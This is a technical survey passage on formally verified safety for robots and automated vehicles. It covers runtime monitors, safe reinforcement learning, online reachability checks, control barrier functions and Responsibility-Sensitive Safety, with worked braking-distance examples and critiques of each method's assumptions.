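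The chain of proofs assumes that the sensor and motor drivers work correctly and that the unverified software cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. The intervals account for rounding but not for sensor errors, although Bohrer and colleagues note that they could in principle include both.

The result was tested on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. Its top speed was 25 cm/s, its laser sensor was accurate to within 3 cm, and each control cycle took about 0.2 seconds. The robot drove straight at an obstacle from 75 cm away, at each of four speeds.

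One controller followed the rules and stopped the robot by itself. A second, deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle. The monitor overruled it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle approached, and followed the obstacle when it moved away.

The test showed that the monitor runs fast enough on cheap hardware and doesn't cause too many false alarms. It provides little evidence about faster vehicles, because the GoPiGo3 needs only about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. A model in which it stops instantly was therefore good enough once the measured distance allowed for those 2.5 cm.

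Bohrer and colleagues simulated hostile obstacles and large sensor errors, and the monitor detected both. They report that braking then kept the robot safe, but the caption of the corresponding plot mentions collisions caused by the environment. The proof does not cover braking in these cases. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work used a different logical foundation, constructive hybrid games, to make the method more robust and extend it to more models.

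### A simulated car that follows waypoints

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* applied the same tools to a car that accelerates and steers. The experiments used AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics the researchers had not written. The planned path was made of lines and arcs, with a tolerance of 1 m around it.

Four controllers and, for comparison, amateur human drivers drove the car on three tracks. One controller steered either hard left or hard right, and the other three steered in proportion to the car's deviation from the path. The controller monitor rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of decisions, depending on the driver and the track. The car's motion failed the plant monitor's check against the model much more often. The table gives the plant monitor's failure rates and the average speeds, omitting the middle of the three proportional controllers.

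| Track | Hard left or right | Proportional, slowest | Proportional, fastest | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 36.8% at 4.3 m/s | 8.2% at 6.3 m/s | 14% at 12.6 m/s | 41.3% at 9.9 m/s |
| Tight turns | 18.6% at 3.8 m/s | 4.0% at 4.0 m/s | 11% at 4.7 m/s | 21.1% at 9.7 m/s |
| Wide, fast curves | did not finish | 66% at 29.5 m/s | 66% at 29.5 m/s | 48% at 28.9 m/s |

The failures had two main causes. AirSim's physics is more complex than the model's, so the car strayed from the ideal arc at high speed, and abrupt steering increased the deviations. Gentle driving fits the model better, so an operator may have to give up some speed to keep the guarantee.

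The researchers observed no safety violations and conclude that well-tuned controllers came close to complying with the model on every track. That conclusion is fair for the two slower tracks. On the fast one, the guarantee did not apply about two-thirds of the time, so the absence of violations during those periods is an ordinary test result. It also seems unlikely that the car could have averaged 29.5 m/s there if it had braked at every failed check, so the monitor may have mostly just recorded the failures.

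The simulated sensors were perfect, as the proof requires. In 2019 the team was preparing to use the same monitors on a physical robot. If the robot's motion fits the same model, the team would not need a new proof. That would save a lot of work, since the original proofs took 279 manual interactions for safety and 589 for liveness.

### Controllers that learn

A controller monitor checks decisions regardless of how the software reached them, so it can also guard a controller that learns. A reinforcement learner tries actions and gradually chooses those that earn a high reward more often, but some that it tries may be dangerous. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, restrict the learner to actions that a verified monitor accepts. At 1 m/s, the indoor robot could then try different curves while the nearest person is 2 m away, but would have to brake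 if that person were only 1.65 m away.

Fulton and Platzer's method protects people during training and afterwards if the world fits the model. When it doesn't, the learner tries to return to conditions the model covers, but isn't guaranteed to succeed. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) check the controller before the vehicle drives. They derive a requirement from the dL model and prove that a trained neural network meets it for every input in a given range. A network that passes needs no controller monitor, but the vehicle still needs a check that the physical world fits the model. On an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, they proved the network safe in some scenarios and found the regions where it was unsafe in others.

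Both methods need a formula that relates the controller's decisions to quantities such as distance and speed. That is difficult if the network receives camera images, because nobody can write a formula that describes every image showing a person 1.65 m away.

### Argus, a guard for end-to-end driving systems

In an end-to-end driving system, a single learned model takes in sensor data, including images, and produces the path the car should follow. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a guard for such systems that checks each path and takes control if the path looks dangerous.

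Argus predicts where the car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds. It assumes that other vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering angle, and that pedestrians continue at the same speed in the same direction. To allow for errors, it enlarges the predicted outlines of other vehicles to as much as twice their size and those of pedestrians by 50%. If the car's outline overlaps another and the predicted collision is not getting further away, Argus records a hazard.

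Argus takes over only after multiple recent hazards, when their number exceeds a threshold tuned on a small set of scenarios. It then drives the car with a conventional car-following model, steers around obstacles, and returns control after a series of safe predictions.

In simulated drives with three end-to-end systems, Argus prevented 64% of violations, which include ignored stop signals as well as collisions. This is a large improvement for systems that are otherwise hard to check, but the figure is an average over the tested scenarios and does not rule out a collision in any one of them.

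The protection Argus provides depends on its predictions. Suppose a pedestrian walking along the kerb at 1.5 m/s turns into the road. One second later, the pedestrian is 2.1 m from the predicted position. Enlarging the pedestrian's half-metre-wide outline by 50% adds only about 12 cm on each side. Argus can correct its prediction in the next frame, but the car may no longer have room to stop. A passively safe car would have allowed for the turn, but it would also have slowed down for every pedestrian who stayed on the pavement.

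## Can a vehicle verify its own plans as it drives?

A vehicle can check each of its plans before acting on it. Computers are fast enough to do this, and in test drives with a BMW, a check took 13 to 26 milliseconds. Each check covers only the present scene and usually assumes that other road users obey the law. Two related methods, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions, describe which states are safe and use that description to correct the vehicle's commands while it drives.

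### One proof or many checks

The dL proofs of passive safety cover every arrangement of obstacles, so their model can't include the lanes and junctions of a particular place. An online check deals with one scene and can use them, but the vehicle has to repeat the check several times a second.

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* argues that every traffic situation is different, and that engineers could not verify them all in advance even if they grouped similar ones. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* adds that theorem proving usually takes manual work and that people must often adapt the formulas to new scenarios. These are fair objections to proofs about particular manoeuvres, such as lane changes, but they apply less to passive safety, whose proof covers any scene because it assumes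 obstacles may go anywhere. That assumption also means a passively safe car has to slow to 3 km/h when an oncoming car passes 2 m away.

PassAvoid, the method for robots with a limited view, already checked its plans online, but it also allowed for obstacles moving in any direction. For road traffic, Althoff and Dolan tested an early version of an online check on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

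### Everywhere that others could lawfully be

In the version of Pek and Althoff, each check has five steps:

1. For every road user nearby, compute the area that they could lawfully occupy at each moment of the next few seconds.
2. Take the intended plan from the ordinary planner, which aims for comfort and considers only what others will most likely do.
3. Find the last point on this plan from which the vehicle can still reach safety.
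4. From that point, plan a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids all the areas from step 1 and ends in a state in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely.
5. If this succeeds, drive the first part of the plan and keep the manoeuvre in reserve. If it fails, continue with the last verified plan, including its fail-safe manoeuvre.

The areas in step 1 are reachable sets, made smaller by assuming that people obey traffic law. The BMW tests assumed that other vehicles could accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and that pedestrians had the same speed and acceleration limits as in the Zurich pedestrian model. A driver following the vehicle must keep a safe distance, so the area for that driver ends just behind the vehicle. If someone breaks a rule, the software can stop assuming that person will follow it and enlarge their area.

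The end state in step 4 can be a standstill, or it can be driving on at a safe distance behind another car. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard, that distance is

v²/(2a) − v_l²/(2a_l) + vδ

Here v, a and δ are the vehicle's speed, braking and reaction time, and v_l and a_l are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. Suppose both drive at 50 km/h, the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, and the one ahead can brake at 5 m/s². The safe distance is then 9 m. With the same braking and reaction time, passive safety would require 81 m even to coast, because the vehicle ahead might instantly turn round and come back at 50 km/h.

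The vehicle may also swerve if a neighbouring lane is free. At 50 km/h, it must start braking 28 m before a stationary obstacle, but by Pek and Althoff's formula it can wait until it is 17 m away if it swerves with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², the highest they allow.

### Why the vehicle stays safe

The safety argument is an induction over planning cycles. The vehicle starts at a standstill, which is safe. If its first plan passes the check, it may drive. Otherwise, it remains stopped.

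While the vehicle carries out a verified plan, it checks the next one. If the next plan passes, the vehicle switches to it. If the next plan fails, or the computer doesn't finish the check in time, the vehicle continues with the old plan. That plan is still valid because the earlier check covered everything that other road users could lawfully do until the end of the plan's fail-safe manoeuvre. The vehicle therefore always has a verified plan. PassAvoid's reserve path works the same way.

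An engineer can also specify where the vehicle may stop, for instance before or after a junction but never on it, whereas passive safety doesn't restrict where it stops.

The resulting property, called legal safety, means that the vehicle never causes an accident as long as everyone else drives lawfully. Pek and Althoff conclude that if a collision happens, one can prove that somebody else broke the rules. But that follows only if the sensors detected everyone, the map was right and the software contained the applicable rules.

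### Recorded traffic and a foam pedestrian

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, applied the method to critical city scenes they recorded in real traffic. The automated vehicle carried out only safe plans, even when its planner did not account for other road users.

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, describes three scenes of this kind from Munich:

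- The vehicle wants to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For three seconds the check rejects the turn, and the fail-safe manoeuvre would stop the vehicle before the junction. Once a cyclist has passed, the turn is verified, and the vehicle completes it ahead of the oncoming cars.
- The vehicle wants to change lanes in front of a car that could still speed up. At first its fail-safe manoeuvre is to swerve back into its old lane. In the next cycle, 0.6 seconds later, it can safely complete the lane change.
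- A pedestrian looking at his phone steps into the road. The vehicle slows down and avoids him.

In the third scene, the pedestrian crossed unlawfully. Pek had removed the rule against crossing for this pedestrian while he was still on the pavement, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. If the rule had stayed in place, the check could have accepted a plan to drive past him, and the guarantee would not have covered him stepping into the road. The safety of pedestrians like him therefore depends on an ordinary prediction of whether they will cross.

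Pek tried three planners in the left-turn and pedestrian scenes, including one that ignored other road users. With that planner, the vehicle braked harder, at up to 6 m/s² at the junction, but still reached its goal. The scenes were recordings, so the other road users could not react to the vehicle.

The 127 test drives with a BMW 7 Series involved real braking and steering but hardly any real traffic. The obstacles were foam dummies and simulated cars. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swung from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW remained safe in all 127 drives. The computer had a desktop processor slowed to 1.2 GHz. The time needed for verification varies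 with the number of road users nearby, so Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a coarse, cautious check and refine it while time remains.

### How often would the check intervene?

Pek and Althoff also checked a person's driving over four trips along a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic. In the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed. They examined each failure by hand.

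| Reason for the failed check | Number | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | no |
| Solver failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | no |
| Car left the mapped area to park | 7 | no |

The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The low rate is encouraging, since the same driver would have failed the passive safety test whenever a car came the other way. But it was measured with a person driving one route, where the car mostly had right of way. Half of the failures came from gaps in the software. An error that made the check too lenient, such as an area that is too small, would not have shown up as a failure.

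Pek also had 31 people rate a cruise control system in a driving simulator, with and without the check. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. The setup favoured the check, because the system without it ignored cars that cut in. BMW Group helped fund the research, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020).

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

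Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats collision avoidance as a game in which the robot chooses its commands to keep the gap to an obstacle as large as possible, and the obstacle moves to make it as small as possible. For every starting state x, the method computes W(x), the smallest gap that occurs between now and some time T if both sides play perfectly. If W(x) is positive, the robot can avoid a collision whatever the obstacle does; otherwise, the obstacle can force one.

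A state with W(x) ≤ 0 resembles an inevitable collision state, except that the obstacle adapts its path to the robot's. For a car that can only brake in front of a wall, the best move is full braking, so W is the distance left when the car has stopped:

W = D − s²/(2b)

Here D is the current distance. If the obstacle can move and the car can't escape, the obstacle will eventually reach the car, so with an unlimited T every state would count as lost. Engineers therefore usually look only a fixed time ahead.

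W has no simple formula for most vehicles, so a computer solves a differential equation on a grid of states. With 50 grid points per variable, three variables give 125,000 states, four give 6.25 million and six give 15.6 billion. Each added variable multiplies the work by 50, so the method soon becomes impractical for detailed models.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* reports the computing time and memory needed for a simple robot with four variables (two for position, one for speed and one for heading). On a 16-core desktop computer, the table for the fixed obstacles in one room took 26 minutes and 1.2 GB. The table for an encounter with a person took only five minutes and 24 MB, because it describes the person's position relative to the robot and so works anywhere in the room. The robot only looks up values while driving, but the obstacle table becomes wrong if somebody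 moves the furniture.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* replaces the tables with neural networks, which can handle up to 13 variables. The networks use the robot's current sensor readings to estimate how much to subtract from the plain distance to get W. This amount is never negative, so a position inside a detected obstacle can never count as safe. In the wall example, the amount would be s²/(2b). If the network's estimate is too small, the system can still classify the robot as safe when it is already driving too fast to stop.

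### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive where the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller must choose commands so that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 (not a hybrid program, as in earlier formulas). At the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall any further and the vehicle can't leave the safe region. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. A common choice is α(h) = kh with a positive constant k. With a larger k, the vehicle may approach the edge faster.

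A safety filter applies this condition to any controller. If the controller's command violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't. For many vehicles, finding that command is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve within milliseconds.

Take a car that drives straight at a wall, with h = D − s²/(2b). The distance D falls at the rate s, and the speed changes at the rate a, so

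dh/dt = −s − sa/b = −s(1 + a/b)

With α(h) = kh, the condition for a moving car becomes

a ≤ b(kh/s − 1)

At the edge, h is zero and the car must brake with its full deceleration b. During this braking dh/dt is zero, so the car's spare room stays constant. This is the static safety proof in another form. The condition h > 0 means D > s²/(2b), the invariant of that proof, and both arguments show that full braking preserves it.

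Suppose the indoor robot is driving at 1 m/s, 0.6 m from a wall, so that h is 0.1 m. If k is 1 per second, a may be at most −0.9 m/s². If the software commands acceleration, the filter brakes at 0.9 m/s² instead. If k is 10 per second, the filter lets the robot coast. The ModelPlex monitor for the simple controller would replace a rejected command with full braking, whereas the filter changes the command only as much as necessary.

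For moving obstacles, one can subtract Vs/b as well, which gives the invariant of passive safety. Full braking again keeps h from falling. The barrier condition needs the same exception that the dL formula makes for a stationary vehicle.

### Actuator limits, sampling and disturbances

The condition guarantees safety only if the vehicle can always satisfy it. Suppose an engineer uses h = D, the plain distance, with k = 3 per second. The condition then becomes a speed limit, s ≤ 3D, which allows the indoor robot to drive at 1 m/s when it is 0.33 m from the wall. To stay within the limit, the robot would then have to brake at 3 m/s², but its brakes deliver only 1 m/s², so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. The function D − s²/(2b) avoids this because it subtracts the distance the robot needs to stop.

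A suitable h is hard to find for complicated vehicles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that computes in each cycle what would happen if the vehicle started a fixed backup manoeuvre now. The closer this manoeuvre comes to violating a limit, the more of it the method blends into the pilot's commands. In 14 test scenarios on an F-16 fighter jet, the method kept the aircraft within its limits even when the pilot tried to break them. The backup manoeuvre plays the same role as a fail-safe manoeuvre on the road.

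The basic condition must also hold at every instant, but a real controller keeps each command for some time. With k = 100 per second, the condition allows the indoor robot, moving at 1 m/s, to accelerate fully when it is 0.52 m from the wall. If it accelerates for 0.05 seconds and then brakes, it hits the wall at about 0.4 m/s. The dL distance test would have required 0.6025 m because it includes the reaction time ε.

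Disturbances cause a third kind of failure. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, h falls at the rate s/2 even under full braking, so a robot at the edge of the safe region leaves it. As in the theorem on weak brakes, the remedy is to calculate with the weakest braking from the start. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of the barrier condition that allow for bounded disturbances, actuator limits, sampling and delays. Each needs its own assumptions and usually a larger safety margin.

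Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can account for actuator limits and bounded disturbances, but an error in the grid or a slow controller can invalidate the result. Online set-based checks can allow for steering errors by enlarging the obstacles, but they fail if the error exceeds the allowance.

### Two safety checks on an indoor robot

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* compared two checks that use the same table of W. The less strict check rejects a planned state only if W is negative there. The stricter one applies the barrier condition to W, so it also rejects a move if W falls too quickly. For comparison, a third planner treated people as stationary obstacles.

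The 57 cm wide robot patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 m room in which one or two people walked around. They did not give way to it while it was moving. The table gives the total times and collisions for three rounds.

| Check | Time, one person (s) | Collisions | Time, two people (s) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 157.6 | 0 | 264.3 | 0 |
| Less strict | 118.2 | 0 | 171.3 | 0 |
| People treated as stationary | 111.5 | 1 | 134.9 | 3 |

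The stricter check made the robot a third slower with one person and 54% slower with two, and in these few rounds it prevented no additional collisions. But in simulation, when a person walked straight at the robot, the stricter check succeeded in all five runs and the less strict one in none.

In theory, the less strict check should have been enough, because W already accounts for how fast the robot can turn and brake. The limited time horizon and the planner's steps of up to half a second probably caused the failures. The stricter check left a margin for such errors, but it used the same table, so its success in these tests doesn't prove that it would keep the robot safe indefinitely.

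### Recent planners that can always stop

Some recent planners assume as little about obstacles as the proof of passive safety does. *Online Generation of Collision-Free Trajectories in Dynamic Environments* (Covic and Lacevic, 2026) assumes only a maximum obstacle speed. Its planner turns a path into a smooth motion and also computes emergency stops. It guarantees, for a limited time, that the robot can stop safely. If the planner can't find a new motion, the robot continues with the previous one.

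The planner can compute a new motion up to 1,000 times a second. Covic and Lacevic tested it on robot arms, sometimes with a person as the obstacle. It still needs to be tested on a vehicle. The 2026 planner for cars with a partly blocked view, which always keeps a braking manoeuvre in reserve, applies a similar idea to roads.

Gao and colleagues make the stronger assumption that each obstacle keeps its current acceleration during a control cycle. This lets their robot pass closer to people. Their simulations included up to 1,000 robots at once. But the guarantee doesn't cover a person who suddenly changes direction within a cycle, and the planner doesn't have to keep enough room to stop.

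### What each method adds to a dL proof

These methods and the dL proofs all rely on a model of the vehicle and of what others can do, but they differ in what they establish about that model.

| Method | What it shows that the dL ground-robot proofs do not | What the dL proofs show that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Online set-based check | This plan is safe in this scene, with its lanes and traffic rules. | The vehicle is passively safe in every scene, even if others break traffic law. |
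| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Which states are truly lost against the worst obstacle, if the calculation is exact. | One result holds for all values of speed, braking and reaction time. |
| Control barrier function | The smallest change to a command that keeps the vehicle safe. | The vehicle is also safe between control decisions, which the basic barrier condition doesn't cover. |

Another advantage of the dL proofs is that KeYmaera X has checked them. Pek and Althoff give their induction as a short written argument, and the software that runs their checks has no machine-checked proof. A programming error in the prediction could therefore let an unsafe plan pass.

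Engineers can combine the two approaches. *SanDRA* (2025) applies set-based checks to driving decisions made by a large language model. On a motorway, its fail-safe manoeuvre can end by switching on a cruise controller already proved correct. The online check then has to cover only the few seconds until the switch, because the earlier proof covers the time after it.

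## What do safety rules based on traffic conventions guarantee?

A car that obeys Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal traffic rules from Mobileye, never causes a collision, as the rules define cause. If all road users obey the rules, no collisions happen. At 50 km/h, RSS lets a car follow another at about 6 m, while passive safety requires 52 m, but RSS's guarantee depends on how other people drive.

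### From duty of care to five rules

In the passive safety proofs, obstacles can move in any direction at full speed. In real traffic, drivers mostly keep to their lanes, and a car ahead doesn't suddenly reverse at 50 km/h. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on such conventions.

Like Fraichard, they accept that no car can rule out being hit, for instance by the cars around it on a motorway. They therefore turned to the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. The law leaves open what is reasonable, so RSS proposes an interpretation that a computer can check. It formalizes five rules:

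1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in too close to other cars.
3. Don't insist on your priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The following distance

For two cars driving in the same direction, the gap must be at least

εs + Aε²/2 + (s + Aε)²/(2b) − s_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The symbols mean the following:

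- s and s_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ε is the rear car's reaction time (RSS calls it ρ).
- A is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first three terms are the static safety distance. The last term is the distance the front car travels while braking as hard as the rules allow.

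Suppose both cars drive at 50 km/h. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car needs 18.2 m to react and stop, and the front car travels at least 12.1 m before stopping, so a gap of 6.1 m is enough. The table shows how the required gap depends on the assumptions about the front car.

| What the other car may do | Effect on the gap (m) | Required distance (m) |
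|---|---|---|
| Turn round instantly and approach at 50 km/h (passive safety) | 34.2 closer | 52.4 |
| Approach in the same lane, but react and brake like the rear car | 18.2 closer | 36.4 |
| Stop dead | none | 18.2 |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² (RSS) | 12.1 farther | 6.1 |

The second row gives the RSS distance for cars that meet head-on in one lane, where both have to brake. RSS allows a separate braking value for each car, because the driver on the wrong side should brake harder.

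The formula for following compares only where the two cars stop, so it requires b to be smaller than B. Suppose the rear car is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², the front car is moving at 12 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. They need 20 m and 18 m to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of 2 m. But with that gap they collide after about 0.3 seconds, because the rear car is initially 8 m/s faster.

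### Sideways distance and the proper response

Cars in neighbouring lanes are often much closer together than the following distance, so RSS also defines a lateral distance. This is the sum of how far each car could drift towards the other during its reaction time and while it stops drifting, plus a small margin for normal wobble. A car drifting at speed u contributes εu + Aε²/2 + (u + Aε)²/(2b), where A and b are now the lateral acceleration and braking values.

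For example, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², sideways braking of 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, two cars driving straight need a sideways gap of 0.39 m. The vehicle therefore need not slow down for an oncoming car that passes 2 m away, whereas passive safety would limit the vehicle to 3 km/h. If the oncoming car drifts over at 1 m/s, the required gap rises to 1.64 m.

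A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. The proper response, which is what the cars must then do, depends on which distance became too short last. If two cars were side by side and one drifts over, both must stop moving towards each other. If one was behind the other, the rear car may accelerate at up to A during its reaction time, and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car may do anything except brake harder than B.

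RSS never requires the front car to speed up for a car close behind it. If it did, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Without such a requirement, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit.

If the other driver doesn't respond properly, rule 5 requires the car to swerve or brake harder if that would prevent the crash, but only if the car can still meet its obligations to everyone else on the road.

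### Right of way and hidden road users

Where two routes cross, one usually has priority, and a car on the other must be able to stop before the crossing. A green light gives priority, but a driver who sees a car stuck in the junction must still brake if there is room to stop. RSS treats pedestrians similarly. They have priority in a residential street, but at a pedestrian crossing where they have a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement, and it must brake for one who steps out only if it can still stop in time.

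RSS needs further assumptions about road users hidden from the car. If the car had to allow for a vehicle coming from behind a building at any speed, it could never pull out of a side street. RSS therefore requires it to allow only for hidden vehicles below a certain speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. Similarly, the car need not allow for a pedestrian running out at full speed from behind a parked bus.

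RSS also lets a driver assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If the car in front is hiding a stationary car and swerves at the last moment, the driver behind may hit the stationary car. At 30 m/s, a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and people on motorways often leave a smaller gap than that.

### What an obedient car can count on

RSS calls a road user responsible for a collision if that road user did not carry out the proper response. An obedient car is therefore never responsible, but this follows from the definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove statements that don't follow so directly:

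- A car that responds properly never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.
- If all road users respond properly, no collisions happen.

Both proofs use induction over time. Before any collision, the situation must become dangerous, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the proper response.

If no road user is hidden, at least one of the two parties in any collision broke a rule. When some are hidden, two parties can collide without either having broken one. In the example with the stationary car, the driver who swerved broke a rule but wasn't in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility is then unclear. They extend the second result to hidden road users, but the printed proof covers only those hidden behind other road users, not behind buildings.

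*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts that a single car can be guaranteed only not to cause accidents, and notes that Althoff's reachability checks take the same approach.

### A verified cruise control

Computer scientists had proved the same following distance safe six years before RSS. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, modelled two cars on a straight lane in dL. The leader may accelerate or brake as it likes within its physical limits. The follower may always brake, but may accelerate or coast only if a distance test succeeds. Rearranged, that test is the RSS formula. With x and x_f for the positions of the follower and the leader, the main part of the invariant is

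x + s²/(2b) < x_f + s_f²/(2B)

In words, the follower's stopping point stays behind the leader's.

They then extended the result to any number of cars. The proof shows that each car stays safely behind all the cars ahead of it, not just the nearest, so small delays can't add up along a queue until a car near the back crashes. In the model, a car changes lanes by disappearing from one lane and appearing in another, and it exists in both while it crosses the line. It may appear only where the gaps in front and behind are safe.

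KeYmaera checked the proof for two cars, but the extension to many cars was proved by hand, as Renshaw, Loos and Platzer (2011) explain in *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*. They built a new prover, KeYmaeraD, and used it to check the case of one lane that any number of cars can join and leave. The original model has straight lanes and perfect sensors.

### Traffic rules in a theorem prover

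*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticizes RSS for stating its rules without a formal logic, which makes it impossible to derive their consequences. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), Strauss and Mitsch stated the rules for driving along a lane in a formal logic and used KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS distances prevent collisions, both for cars that follow each other and for cars that meet head-on.

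They also proved that the distances are minimal. This is a diamond statement, meaning that if the gap is any shorter, at least one permitted run ends in a collision. In the example, nobody can reduce the 6.1 m without changing an assumption. Their printed formula leaves out the square of the reaction time in one term, so the original RSS paper is the better source for it. The lateral distance is still to be done, and it is harder because a car can reverse its sideways motion at any moment but has to stop before it can reverse along the road.

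The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to keep a safe distance but doesn't define that distance. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, supplied a definition and proved it correct in the theorem prover Isabelle. They also verified programs that check whether a car is keeping that distance. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) applied the method to more rules in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. They first write a rule in logic, keeping vague phrases such as "maintaining safe distance". They then replace each phrase with a verified condition on position, speed and acceleration, and Isabelle generates code that monitors whether a car complies. Such a proof can't establish that a court would read the rule the same way.

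### Reaching a goal under RSS

RSS covers how a car avoids collisions, but not how it reaches its destination. Suppose a car in the left lane of a motorway has to stop at a certain point on the hard shoulder. It could obey RSS by braking whenever another vehicle is too close, and still miss that point. Goal-aware RSS, which Hasuo and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the rules to cover reaching the goal.

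*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) summarizes the method. It uses a program logic called dFHL, whose statements have four parts: a starting condition P, a program α, a goal Q and a safety condition S. A statement means that if P is true at the start, then α ends, Q is true when it ends, and S is true throughout. In dL, safety and reaching the goal usually need separate statements (box for safety, diamond for the goal).

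The researchers divide the manoeuvre of stopping on the hard shoulder into changing to the middle lane, changing to the shoulder and stopping at the right place. They then work backwards, so the conditions under which the car can stop correctly become part of the goal of the change to the shoulder, and so on back to the start. The result is a condition that the car can check while it is still in the left lane, to find out whether there is enough room to complete the whole manoeuvre.

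In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) search for such manoeuvres on a grid of cells, in discrete time steps. Their algorithms handle following, crossing, overtaking and platooning (driving in a close convoy). The grid makes the search easier but doesn't represent exact braking distances, so they suggest combining their approach with a logic such as dFHL to verify the controller that carries out the plan.

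### Who chooses the numbers?

An RSS guarantee is only as reliable as its parameter values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for the reaction time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. At 50 km/h these values give a distance of 18.4 m, three times the earlier 6.1 m, though the same theorem covers both.

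If the values are too optimistic, the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a car keeps the 6.1 m gap and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at 5.4 m/s (19 km/h). Under the rules, the front driver is responsible for the collision because they braked too hard, even if a child ran into the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this problem. A higher B covers more real cars but makes driving more defensive, and with an unlimited B every car ahead counts as stationary. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. This is reasonable because every proof about a vehicle needs such numbers, and making them public helps. But somebody still has to measure how hard cars actually brake, and a regulator who wants traffic to flow will be tempted to choose a low B.

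The rules also assume that the car has accurate information about where all other road users are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose at least two independent systems to detect each object. If the systems fail independently, the probability that both miss the same object is the product of their small individual probabilities of missing it. The researchers hope this will let them support a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving with only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. But fog or low sun could impair both systems at once, and the calculation would then greatly underestimate the risk that both miss an object.

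### Blame and harm

A car can obey RSS and still kill somebody. Suppose it drives at 50 km/h towards a crossing, and a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, against a red light. The car reacts within 0.1 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. RSS does not require the car to slow down beforehand, and under its rules the car is not responsible for the collision.

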